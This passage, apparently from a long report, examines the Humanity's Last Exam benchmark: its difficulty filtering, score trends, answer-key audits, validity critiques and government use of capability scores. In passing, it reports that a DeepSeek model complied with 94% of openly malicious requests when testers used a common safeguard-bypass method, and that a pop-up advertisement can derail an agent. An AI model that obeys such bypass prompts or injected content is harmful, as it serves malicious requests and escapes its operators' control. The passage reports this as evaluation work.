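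Real models have more in common than this. Grok 2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was not used in the filtering and still scored only 3.0%. But the effect makes some of the early comparisons unreliable. On the text-only questions, o1 scored 7.8%, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 8.5% and o3-mini 13.4%. Of these three, only o1 was used in the filtering, which removed every exact-match question it answered correctly. On an unfiltered set, it might have beaten DeepSeek-R1.

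Filtering does make progress easier to follow. Suppose a new model gets the harder 500 questions right 30% of the time instead of 2%, and is no better at the easier ones. Its score on the unfiltered test rises from 31% to 45%. On the questions left after three failed attempts, it rises from 6% to 32%, nearly twice the gain, because almost all of those questions are the harder ones, where the model improved. The people who make safety benchmarks at CAIS would also want a test that shows progress clearly, though for different reasons.

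But part of an early rise in score can come from a model becoming more consistent on questions it could already answer. In the example, 200 of the 690 questions that survive a single failed attempt are ones the model already answers correctly more often than not. If a later version gets these right 95% of the time and is no better at the rest, its score rises from 19% to 29%. A stricter filter reduces this gain, to about 2 points if the model must fail three times. Nobody has published enough repeated runs on HLE's rejected and accepted questions to show how large the effect was in practice.

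### How the scores rose

People quote different figures for a model's score on HLE. Phan and colleagues' leaderboard, run by Scale AI, covers all 2,500 public questions and tests models without tools such as a search engine. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* leaves out the questions with images, which keeps 86% of the set and includes models that can't read images. Other organisations also run the exam, including Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models for its customers. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes its methods. Its tests are mainly text-based, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports one of its HLE results. On 22 September 2026, CAIS and Scale AI introduced HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions, for which Scale Labs keeps a separate leaderboard.

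| When | Questions | Model | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, early 2025 | Full set | o1 | 8.0% | Phan and colleagues |
| August 2025 | Full set | GPT-5 | 25.3% | Phan and colleagues |
| March 2026 | Text only | Highest entry | 37.7% | Scale Labs |
| May 2026 | Full set | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | Phan and colleagues |
| Mid-2026 | Artificial Analysis' own run | Claude Fable 5 | 53% | *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* |
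| Autumn 2026 | HLE-Diamond | Highest entry | 60.6% | Scale Labs |
| November 2026 | Full set | Highest entry | 54.8% | Phan and colleagues |

Only the four full-set rows form a proper series. The best score rose by about 17 points between the launch and August 2025, and by another 21 by May 2026. It then gained only 8 points in nearly seven months. Progress appears to have slowed, but the dates are when the leaderboard showed each score, and the makers don't test every model as soon as it comes out. Some questions may also be impossible to get right because the official answer is wrong.

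The other scores from the same period show how easily a reader can be confused. In February 2026 Live Science gave the record as 48.4%, for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. A month later the highest entry on Scale's text-only leaderboard was 37.7%. In May the full-set leaderboard had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 46.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 44.3%, and it still had no entry at 48.4% in November. So "mid-40s in early 2026" is about right for the full set, but someone who looked only at the text-only leaderboard in March would have put the state of the art 9 or 10 points lower. (Even for o1 the figures vary. Live Science gives 8.3% at the launch, which is well within the margin of error of the 8.0% in the paper.)

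Claude Fable 5 scored 53%, but Anthropic's safeguards made it refuse 9% of the exam's questions. If Artificial Analysis counted these refusals as wrong answers, the model was right on about 58% of the questions it did answer, and its score depends partly on Anthropic's caution rather than only on the model's academic knowledge.

By November 2026, one model stood clearly apart from the rest on the full-set leaderboard. Scale counts a model as better than another only if the bottom of its 95% margin of error is above the top of the other's. The leader scored 54.8%, with a margin of 1.9 points, well clear of the runner-up at 46.5%. But the next five models scored between 44.3% and 46.5%, with margins of about 2 points each, so they all tied for second place. Their scores are too close for a test of 2,500 questions to separate by that rule, but they are far below 100%, so the test isn't saturated.

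Calibration error fell as well, from 83% for o1 to 50% for GPT-5 and 39% for the leader in November 2026. Some of this fall could follow automatically from higher accuracy. A model that reported 93% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of 85% if it got 8% right, and 38% if it got 55% right. But the runner-up has almost the same accuracy as the third-placed model, and a calibration error of 20% instead of 51%. Because the root-mean-square error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, the runner-up's average confidence can't have been more than about 67%, well below the 93% in the example.

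Zoom, the video-call company, created *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* because it thought Scale had caused confusion about the true record by excluding tools. There is a good reason to allow a search engine and a calculator when testing what an AI system can do for its users, since the users will have both. But HLE's questions and answers have been public since early 2025, so a system that searches the web might find the answers. HLE's makers also used the search tools of early 2025 to remove easily searchable questions. A better search tool may find answers that those tools missed, and the resulting gain would not show that the model had learned more mathematics or biology.

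Scores on HLE-Diamond are higher than on the full set. In autumn 2026 the top three scores on Scale Labs' leaderboard were 60.6%, 55.0% and 53.2%, the third from Google's Gemini 4 Argon. HLE-Diamond has only 1,000 questions, so the margins of error are wider, at about 3 points either way. Figures circulating in November were higher: 80.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 72.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 71.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Newer models could account for the difference, but the 80% figure can't be confirmed from Scale's autumn list. It would also be wrong to compare that figure with full-set scores and report a 25-point jump, because the makers chose the Diamond questions partly for their quality, and dropping questions with wrong official answers raises scores even if no model has improved.

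Contamination is harder to rule out for any of these figures. HLE has a private question set for checking whether models have learned the public questions, but in November 2026 its leaderboard still reported no private-set results. Some of the rise from 8% to 55% may come from answers that models learned from the published exam, and outsiders can't tell how much. Releasing private-set scores for even a few of the leading models could largely settle the question.

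### What it means for such a test to last

After 22 months the full set had not saturated, since the best model still missed 45% of the questions. MMLU's top score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to above 90% by the time HLE came out. HLE's top score rose about as many points, from 8.0% to 54.8%, in less than half the time, although a point may not be equally hard to gain on both tests. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, dates from 2023, but "Humanity's Last Exam" already listed it with MMLU as a test on which high scores were no longer strong signals of progress.

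A benchmark can also go out of use before it saturates. By 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis had moved the original HLE to a list of "Legacy Evaluations", which also included GPQA Diamond, a harder version of MMLU, and problems from a 2025 mathematics contest. HLE-Diamond took its place and counts for 10% of the company's overall index. The index has nine tests, four of which are new versions or selections of tests on the legacy list. One of the four, a physics test called CritPt, now contributes only the hardest 40 of its 70 problems. Benchmarks are now routinely replaced with harder or cleaner versions, as HLE was.

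The difficulty filter could not have prevented this. When the organisers accepted a question, they knew that half a dozen models of late 2024 had got it wrong, but not by how much. The filter could not distinguish a question that the next model would answer from one that no model would answer for twenty years. Two exams could both start at 5%, one made up of obscure facts that happened to be missing from the models' training data and the other of problems that need several new ideas. Their launch scores would be the same, even though the first exam could be obsolete within a year.

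Contributors also had little reason to write questions much harder than models could answer. A question went to the reviewers only if the models failed it, so a contributor could stop once a question was just hard enough to defeat them all. The bigger prizes and the reviewers' graduate-level standard, however, encouraged questions that experts would find impressive. It is hard to say how strong each influence was, but the best score tripled within about seven months of the launch, which suggests that many questions were only slightly too hard for the models of 2024.

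To keep an exam separating the best models for longer, its makers have to do more than filter the questions once. They can also score it more strictly, which can reveal differences between models without harder questions. On the simple tasks collected by Kelly and colleagues, 12 models all scored between 98.5% and 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, but between 18.6% and 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently.

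Test makers can also keep adding questions, as CAIS does with HLE-Rolling, a continually updated version of the exam. In the release of 17 September 2026, CAIS corrected mistakes and replaced some easy questions with harder ones from its held-out set. It wants researchers to have another test to use when models reach the highest score that the original set's faulty answers allow.

New questions make it harder to compare scores over time. Suppose a model gets 55% on a set of 2,500 questions. The makers then replace 250 questions that it always gets right with 250 that it gets right 10% of the time. It loses 225 correct answers and its score drops to 46%, a decline of 9 points in a model that hasn't changed. CAIS had advised benchmark designers against updates for this reason. But a fixed exam becomes less useful as models improve, and an updated one has to start a new series of scores each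 time unless its makers retest the old models.

The original paper said HLE was meant to be the "final" benchmark of its kind. This probably means that its questions were so close to the limits of what experts know that, once models could answer them, a harder exam with short, checkable answers would have little point. Phan and colleagues can't have meant that better models would keep failing it, because they wrote that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly and thought a score above 50% plausible by the end of 2025.

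The makers' later work doesn't fit that reading very well, since they had harder questions of the same sort in reserve and went on to collect thousands more. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the *Nature* version of January 2026, dropped the word "final". But in November 2026 the leaderboard's introduction still described HLE as "the last academic exam of its kind for AI", a few lines below the notice about replacing easy questions with harder ones.

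## What a score says about expert-level ability

By November 2026, the best model had answered 54.8% of HLE's questions correctly. Readers usually want to know how close that makes the model to a human expert, but "expert-level" can mean at least three things. A model might answer questions that experts wrote. It might match an expert in that expert's own field, for example by answering as many unfamiliar questions about bird anatomy as an ornithologist can. Or it might do an expert's work, which for the ornithologist includes deciding what to study, dissecting specimens and noticing that a textbook is wrong.

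HLE tests whether a model can answer questions written by experts. Phan and colleagues wrote that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or artificial general intelligence (roughly, the ability to do any intellectual task that a person can). They contrast the exam's structured academic problems with open-ended research. A contributor who turned a year of laboratory work into one question had already chosen the problem, run the experiments and made sure there was a single short answer, so the model only has to find that answer.

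### The missing human score

To say that a model matches an expert, we need to know how experts score. The HLE paper reports results only for models, yet its abstract describes a significant gap between models and "the expert human frontier". That frontier is assumed from the combined knowledge of nearly 1,000 people, each of whom presumably knew the answers to their own questions.

No individual could get close to 100% on Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose the exam had 100 subjects with 25 questions each, and a musicologist got 90% right in musicology and 2% everywhere else. She would answer 72 of the 2,500 questions correctly, or 2.9%, which is less than o1 scored at the launch. Every model now looks superhuman when compared with her but far behind when compared with 100%. A fairer comparison would test specialists on questions in their own field that they hadn't written.

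In February 2026, Live Science reported that human experts score "around 90%" in their respective domains. People often repeat the number, but it isn't a usable human baseline for HLE, because Live Science gave no source for it and the results in the HLE paper don't include it. It may come from confusion with MMLU, which the same article discusses. Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated expert accuracy on MMLU at 89.8%, partly by guesswork.

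There are reasons to expect a lower figure. Contributors could write questions based on their own experiments, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that outside reviewers often find such answers difficult to verify. When experts checked the exam for its makers, they sometimes confirmed an answer only because one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed. A specialist sitting the exam alone would have got such a question wrong.

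The closest known attempt to have people take HLE was an audit in which students from leading American universities solved a sample of the questions in full. The exam's makers used the students' work to find mistakes in the questions, not to grade the students. A proper human baseline would need several specialists in each subject, with enough time and no access to the answers. That would be expensive for more than a hundred subjects but feasible for five or six. The MATH benchmark had a very small human baseline, in which a student and an Olympiad medallist worked through 20 problems.

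### Checking the answer key

An answer-key error is a question whose official answer is wrong or disputed, so that a correct reply loses the point. HLE's difficulty filter made these errors more common, because when the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong and the question passes the filter. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 logged attempts had a wrong official answer, and the models were marked wrong on all of them. Those 2,100 attempts would make up 16% of the 13,000 that went to the reviewers, who did not have to verify every answer.

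In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for scientific research, published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that FutureHouse used independent specialists and Crow, an AI agent that searches scientific papers, and found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of incorrect or misleading answers at 29%. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

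The audit's 30% figure applies only to the 321 chemistry and biology questions it covered. The questions it flagged number about 96, less than 4% of the full exam, and the audit can't establish the error rate in other subjects such as mathematics. An answer that conflicts with the literature also isn't always wrong, because some contributors drew on their own unpublished results.

HLE's makers ran their own audits, which an appendix to the paper describes. Expert reviewers from leading American research universities examined 200 questions, and the original authors could reply to any objection. The makers looked for patterns in the faulty questions, such as answers that depended on rounded numbers or contributors whose submissions had often been rejected. They removed or revised similar questions throughout the exam, and had experts examine another 200. Phan and colleagues put the final rate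 of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the public set. If this estimate rests on 200 questions, its margin of error is about 5 points either way. (It can't be a simple count, because 15.4% of 200 is 30.8 questions.)

Phan and colleagues then reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, as FutureHouse had proposed, and found disagreement on about 18%. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, when they counted every question that drew an objection from even one reviewer. The counting rule matters because experts make mistakes too. Suppose three reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound question. At least one of them will object 27% of the time, but two or more will do so only about 3% of the time. Phan and colleagues therefore defend using several reviewers and letting the question's author reply. Their procedure could also miss real errors, because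 an author who knows an obscure topic better than the reviewers may talk them out of a correct objection.

The most thorough check, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came in February 2026 from a team at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. The team judged the problem, the official answer and the worked explanation separately for all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists gave their verdicts, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts then decided. They approved 668 questions without changes.

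If a question seemed faulty but fixable, two independent teams proposed corrections that kept its original purpose, and the in-house experts chose between them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, often because the team lacked the expertise or evidence to settle them. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so a history question they couldn't confirm went into the uncertain group.

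Not all of the other 73% of HLE is wrong, because many revisions concerned only the worked explanation, which has no effect on a model's score, and others fixed notation. In computer science, formatting errors that affected the meaning made up 94.6% of the defects in the problems themselves. But most defective answers were plainly incorrect rather than incomplete or vague, from around 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. According to one official answer, a complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements resulted from a problem in the reticular formation, a network running through the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

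Some repairs are open to dispute. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. One question was how often the second model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The official answer was less than 100%, because graphics processors can produce slightly different numbers when they do the same calculation in different ways. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, reasoning that the question was about the theory. An engineer who had seen the discrepancy in practice might still prefer the original answer.

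They then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. In the table, "repaired" means that they changed the problem or the answer.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
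| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model gained about 8 to 12 points on the whole exam, and their order stayed the same apart from a tie. A researcher could therefore have used the faulty exam to identify the strongest model, but an official who wanted to know how much of the exam that model could do would have underestimated it by 8 points.

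For most of the models, the gain on the whole exam is about 26% of the gain on the repaired questions. If nothing else changed, Zhai and colleagues must have repaired the problem or the answer in roughly a quarter of the text-only questions. The makers' figure of 15.4% is well below this, but it counts only disagreements that remained after discussion, while a repair can correct a symbol that no reader would have misunderstood.

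The repaired questions were also easier than the rest for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 got 43% of them right after the repairs, compared with about 24% of the questions that Zhai and colleagues left alone. The difficulty filter may explain this, because an easy question could get past it only if the official answer was wrong.

The repair method could also have contributed. AI models helped propose the corrections, and experts might look again at a question because every model had failed it. They would then be more likely to find errors that lowered models' scores than errors that raised them. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' answers only as supporting evidence and left the decisions to experts, which limits the problem but may not remove it.

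Answer-key errors also distort the confidence figures. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% on the repaired questions, and from 45% to 36% on the whole exam. A model that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, so some of the overconfidence that HLE's makers reported came from errors in the exam.

### What the errors do to a score

Let $e$ be the share of questions with a wrong official answer, and $a$ the model's accuracy on the sound questions. Let $r$ be the share of the faulty questions on which the model happens to give the official answer anyway. The reported score $s$ is then

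$$s = (1-e)\,a + e\,r.$$

If a model never reproduces a wrong official answer, $r$ is zero and its accuracy on the sound questions is $a = s/(1-e)$. In May 2026 Scale AI listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 46.4%. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model would score 85%, and Gemini answered 46.4/85, or about 55%, of the sound questions correctly.

The assumption that $r$ is zero fails for several reasons. If a five-option question has the wrong option marked as correct, a random guess will match it one time in five. A model may have learned the same mistake as the question's author, perhaps from the same textbook. Some faults are small enough that a model can work out what the author meant and give the expected answer. The next table shows how to read a score of 46.4% under different assumptions.

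| Share of wrong official answers | Accuracy on sound questions if models never match a wrong answer | Accuracy on sound questions if they match 20% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 49% |
| 15% | 55% | 51% |
| 25% | 62% | 55% |

Gemini 3 Pro's results show how much faulty questions can matter. It scored 40.4% on the original text-only exam. If about 26% of the questions were faulty and it had failed them all, its accuracy on the others would have been 55%. But it matched the official answer on 19% of the faulty ones, so its accuracy on the others was only about 48%. Some of the matched answers were correct, since some of the repairs changed only the wording of a problem.

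A model trained on HLE's published answers may also reproduce the wrong ones from memory. If 15% of the published answers are wrong, a score well above 85% on the original set would suggest contamination rather than exceptional knowledge.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 15% of the key is wrong and models never match a wrong answer by luck, these errors account for about a sixth of the answers marked wrong for a model scoring 8%, a third for one scoring 54.8%, and three quarters for one scoring 80%. Beyond that point, scores would soon stop rising even if models kept improving.

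The makers have responded to this problem by publishing new versions. After criticism of the answer key, Phan and colleagues announced HLE-Rolling, a continually updated exam, so that they could keep acting on reported mistakes. HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 existing questions, is meant to give a cleaner measurement by leaving out weaker ones.

If only 3% of HLE-Diamond's answers were wrong, a score of 60.6% would mean at most 62.5% on the questions with correct answers, so a reader could treat the reported score as roughly accurate. But selecting questions can also change the mix of subjects and the average difficulty. And even with fewer errors in the answer key, we still wouldn't know how a specialist would score.

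### Whether exams mean the same thing for models

An exam whose answer key has no errors could still be a poor test of expertise. Construct validity is how well a score measures the ability it is said to measure. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who study technology and business, questioned HLE's validity in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026). The article first appeared in The Conversation, two days after the *Nature* paper.

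Riemer and Peter begin with the bar exam. A person who does well on it will probably be a competent lawyer, because the knowledge needed to pass carries over to the job. An equally good score from a language model shows that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions, but not that it can calm a nervous client or exercise judgement in an ambiguous case. They consider it a category error to infer human-like ability from the score, like concluding that a calculator understands mathematics because it is quick at sums.

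This is a good reason not to apply the evidence about people to models, but a model's exam score might still predict how well it does legal or scientific work. To find out, someone would have to compare the two across many models. Ren and colleagues' study of capability benchmarks is only partial evidence. It suggests that a model that is good at one academic test is usually good at others, but none of the tests measured performance in a job.

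Riemer and Peter also argue that people have intelligence before they have language, while a language model has only language. If they are right, a model might never understand chemistry the way a chemist does. This wouldn't matter for many purposes. A company that wants answers about solvents, or an official worried about who else might get those answers, cares mainly about whether they are right.

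Their third objection concerns incentives. Developers train models to do well on leaderboards, which Riemer and Peter compare to cramming, except that a student who crams may come to understand the subject. They conclude that the rise in HLE scores means only that models have become better at the kinds of questions in the exam. This conclusion is too strong, because a model that had become better at science in general would also score higher. Private-set results could help rule out memorisation, but showing how far the improvement extended would take different kinds of tests.

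Riemer and Peter prefer benchmarks such as OpenAI's GDPval, whose tasks are based on real work products such as project documents and data analyses. GDPval comes closer than HLE to measuring whether a model can do an expert's work. They also advise people to write tests based on their own needs. HLE is of little use for choosing a customer service model, since 41% of its questions are mathematics.

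They also call any discussion of superintelligence science fiction, which doesn't follow from their argument. If exam scores are weak evidence of wider ability, they can't show that models lack it either. By November 2026 Kelly and colleagues could cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Progress on an open problem is much better evidence of research ability than a high HLE score, because nobody knew the answer in advance.

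Tung Nguyen, a computer scientist who contributed to the exam, makes a more modest claim for it. He told Texas A&M (2026), his university, that HLE is "a method for understanding where these systems are strong and where they struggle". The exam can do this without a human baseline or any theory of intelligence, but readers need the results by subject because the overall score isn't much help. The subject results are imprecise. Engineering has about 100 questions, so an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of 10 percentage points either way.

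### Hard questions and easy ones

Teachers have a different objection to HLE. EdTech Hub's *Humanity's Last Exam and education in AI* (2025) notes that educational tests usually concentrate on a subject's main ideas and don't use unusual questions to infer whether a student has grasped them. HLE consists almost entirely of unusual questions. That inference might work reasonably well for people, because someone who can answer a graduate question about chemical reactions can nearly always balance a simple equation. A model's success on the harder task is much weaker evidence that it can do the easier one.

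Humanity's First Exam is a benchmark of simple tasks that Google DeepMind published in November 2026. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues started from widely shared posts about models' silly mistakes and divided the tasks into narrow skills, so that a failure would show what had gone wrong. They then wrote new questions that people could solve without special knowledge, and grouped them into sets of four closely related versions.

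The five best models can solve nearly all of these tasks, but they averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently the reliability gap. It ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across the 18 models they tested. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

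These figures don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. Like HLE's organisers, Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models got wrong. They accepted a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and they also wanted failures that would look absurd to a reader. But this selection can't account for the main result, that models able to solve nearly all of these tasks still fail some of them unpredictably.

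The same distinction applies to HLE, where a score normally counts one answer to each question. Suppose one model always answers the same 55% of the questions correctly and always misses the rest, while a second has a 55% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. Both would score about 55%. If a model had to answer a question correctly four times out of four to get the point, the first would still score 55%, but the second would score about 9%. Someone who wanted to rely on a model's answers as they would on a specialist's would need to know which kind of model they had.

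## What governments do with capability scores

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives informing policymaking as one purpose of releasing HLE's questions. Policy use of a score can be divided into three degrees. A score is *mentioned* if it illustrates a point in a report whose conclusions would be the same without it. It is *weighed* if an official body combines it with other evidence, and a different score could have changed the body's judgement. It is a *trigger* if a rule or decision attaches a consequence to it, such as a duty to notify a regulator.

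Suppose a transport ministry is interested in software that reads handwritten accident reports. Its annual review might mention that the best program now reads 92% of them correctly. A purchasing panel might weigh that score against price and speed. If a regulation bans any program that scores below 95%, the score triggers a refusal.

### Reports written for policymakers

The AI Index, an annual collection of data from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists policymakers first among its intended readers, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The 2025 edition cited HLE as one of the "more challenging benchmarks" that researchers had built because popular tests were saturated, as systems-analysis.ru notes. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the first highlight of the chapter on technical performance is that leading models gained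 30 percentage points on HLE in a year, from under 10% to 38.3%.

The highlight mentions HLE prominently, but only as an example of its general claim that AI is outpacing its benchmarks and surpassing human-level performance. HLE is an odd example of either, because the best model scores 38.3%, so the test isn't saturated, and nobody has measured how well people do on it. HLE isn't among the 11 benchmarks in the AI Index's own chart of models against human baselines.

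The chapter's main findings about competition depend on a different source, the Arena leaderboard, which turns users' votes between pairs of answers into chess-style ratings. In March 2026 the best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. Stanford HAI calls this a 2.7% lead and concludes that the gap between the two countries has effectively closed. But a percentage lead means little on this scale, because it has no natural zero. Under the usual formula, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a small lead, but the ratings reflect which answers people prefer, which may have little to do with whether a model can repair software or attack a network.

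A number's meaning can also change before it reaches a policymaker. Another highlight reports error rates of up to 42% on widely used benchmarks, the highest being for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The chart behind it has an axis labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. The accompanying text gives the method's best precision as 84%, which is 42 out of 50. So the 42 may be a count of faulty questions among 50 suspects, not an error rate for GSM8K. An official with no reason to check the axis label would conclude that nearly half the test was faulty.

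More than 100 independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with an advisory panel that includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its survey of what AI can currently do uses MMLU, GPQA, FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics problems) and SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in real software), but not HLE. It also uses the length of tasks that AI agents can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. The report makes no specific recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources points out in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), so even these tests have limited influence on policy.

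The Safety Report also warns policymakers not to read too much into benchmarks. It describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well on tests but worse in practice. For instance, a simple pop-up advertisement can derail an agent's task. In one study, an agent wrote working code but left people a lot of work on its documentation and formatting. HLE is further from practical work than most of the tests the report cites.

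HLE did feature in the publicity for an earlier update to the Safety Report. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* cites leading systems' rise from about 5% to about 25% on HLE during 2025, along with a similar rise on FrontierMath, as evidence of fast progress that policymakers had to deal with. (The best score at launch was 8.0%, so "about 5%" slightly exaggerates the rise.) This is roughly the use HLE's makers wanted, since the scores quickly give a reader with no technical background a sense of how fast AI is improving. But HLE is again only mentioned, and the FrontierMath scores alone would have supported the argument.

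### Government evaluators

The clearest case of a government using HLE comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and unrelated to CAIS. In July 2026 CAISI, which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, evaluated GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that its developer, Z.ai, lets anyone download and run. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that it was probably the most capable such model at its release, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The assessment lists HLE among "historical benchmarks" whose results still count toward the overall estimate.

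CAISI adapts a method from educational testing, item response theory, which puts models and questions on a single scale. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and question $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the chance that the model answers correctly is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}.$$

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when the question's difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, then scales them so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, CAISI (2026) scored it at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance.

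HLE can have only a small influence on such an estimate. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to each of five subject areas and to each benchmark within an area. Otherwise, HLE's 2,500 questions would far outweigh a mathematics contest with 30. The GLM-5.2 assessment lists five science and knowledge benchmarks, including the historical ones, so if CAISI kept the same weighting, HLE contributed 4% or 5% of the total. Its effect on GLM-5.2's estimate was probably indirect, because the published results include no HLE score for that model. Older models' HLE answers help determine those models' positions on the scale, which affects the estimated difficulty of the other questions they answered, some of which GLM-5.2 also attempted.

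The largest gaps between GLM-5.2 and the strongest American models were on tests of software and hacking. The table compares GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| FrontierScience | Solve science olympiad problems | 74.5% | 83.0% |
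| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult hacking challenges | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench | Turn a known flaw in a browser engine into an attack | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The two models look nearly equal on GPQA alone. HLE would probably have separated them better, since no model is close to its ceiling, yet CAISI retired HLE and kept GPQA among its current tests. Saturation can't be the reason, but HLE's disputed answer key and the cost of running 2,500 long questions on every model may each have contributed.

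HLE is missing from the published results of two earlier evaluations. CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on eight benchmarks. The model trailed GPT-5 by half a point on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 33.5 points on the hacking exercises in Cybench. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro lists nine benchmarks without HLE, although its chart of capabilities over time uses 16, and HLE may be one of the others. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model looked about two months behind the leading American ones. CAISI put the lag at about eight months, using tests it had committed to before seeing the results, two of which had questions that developers couldn't simply download.

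That is hard to reconcile with the AI Index's finding, a few weeks earlier, that the gap between the two countries had effectively closed. The two comparisons use different models, but the larger difference is that one is based on which answers people prefer and the other on whether a model completed a task. Two ministers who had each read a different comparison could reasonably favour different policies on Chinese models.

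Officials have used CAISI's results in policy arguments. Its evaluation of three older DeepSeek models in September 2025 used 19 benchmarks, and the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In CAISI's announcement, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the result showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But President Trump had ordered the evaluation of Chinese models in his AI Action Plan, before any of these scores existed. The announcement also drew on security findings, which an exam score could not have provided. For example, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

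Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), keeps HLE in its library of ready-to-run tests, but that doesn't show officials rely on it. The milestones in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concern practical abilities. In chemistry and biology, models now outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. In cybersecurity, models could complete apprentice-level tasks in 2023, and by 2025 they could complete tasks that typically need ten years' experience. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour has risen from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40%.

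No publicly known official decision is based on an HLE score. The closest case is CAISI's July assessment, in which HLE was a small part of an estimate that imposed no obligations.

### Where the law refers to benchmarks

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators are to evaluate "on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve.

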